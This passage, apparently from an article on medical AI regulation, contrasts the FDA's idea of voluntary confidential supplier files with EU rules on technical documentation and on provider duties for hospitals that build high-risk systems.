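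The FDA has suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their training data, safeguards and commitments to announce updates. A device manufacturer could refer to a file if the supplier gave permission. Suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information, though, and a file held by the FDA wouldn't let hospitals inspect the model.

EU law divides the responsibility more explicitly. Model makers must give technical documentation to companies and hospitals that build on their models. A hospital that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's legal duties, including those in Article 15. But device law lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without an independent assessment, so a tool built this way may fall outside the high-risk rules.
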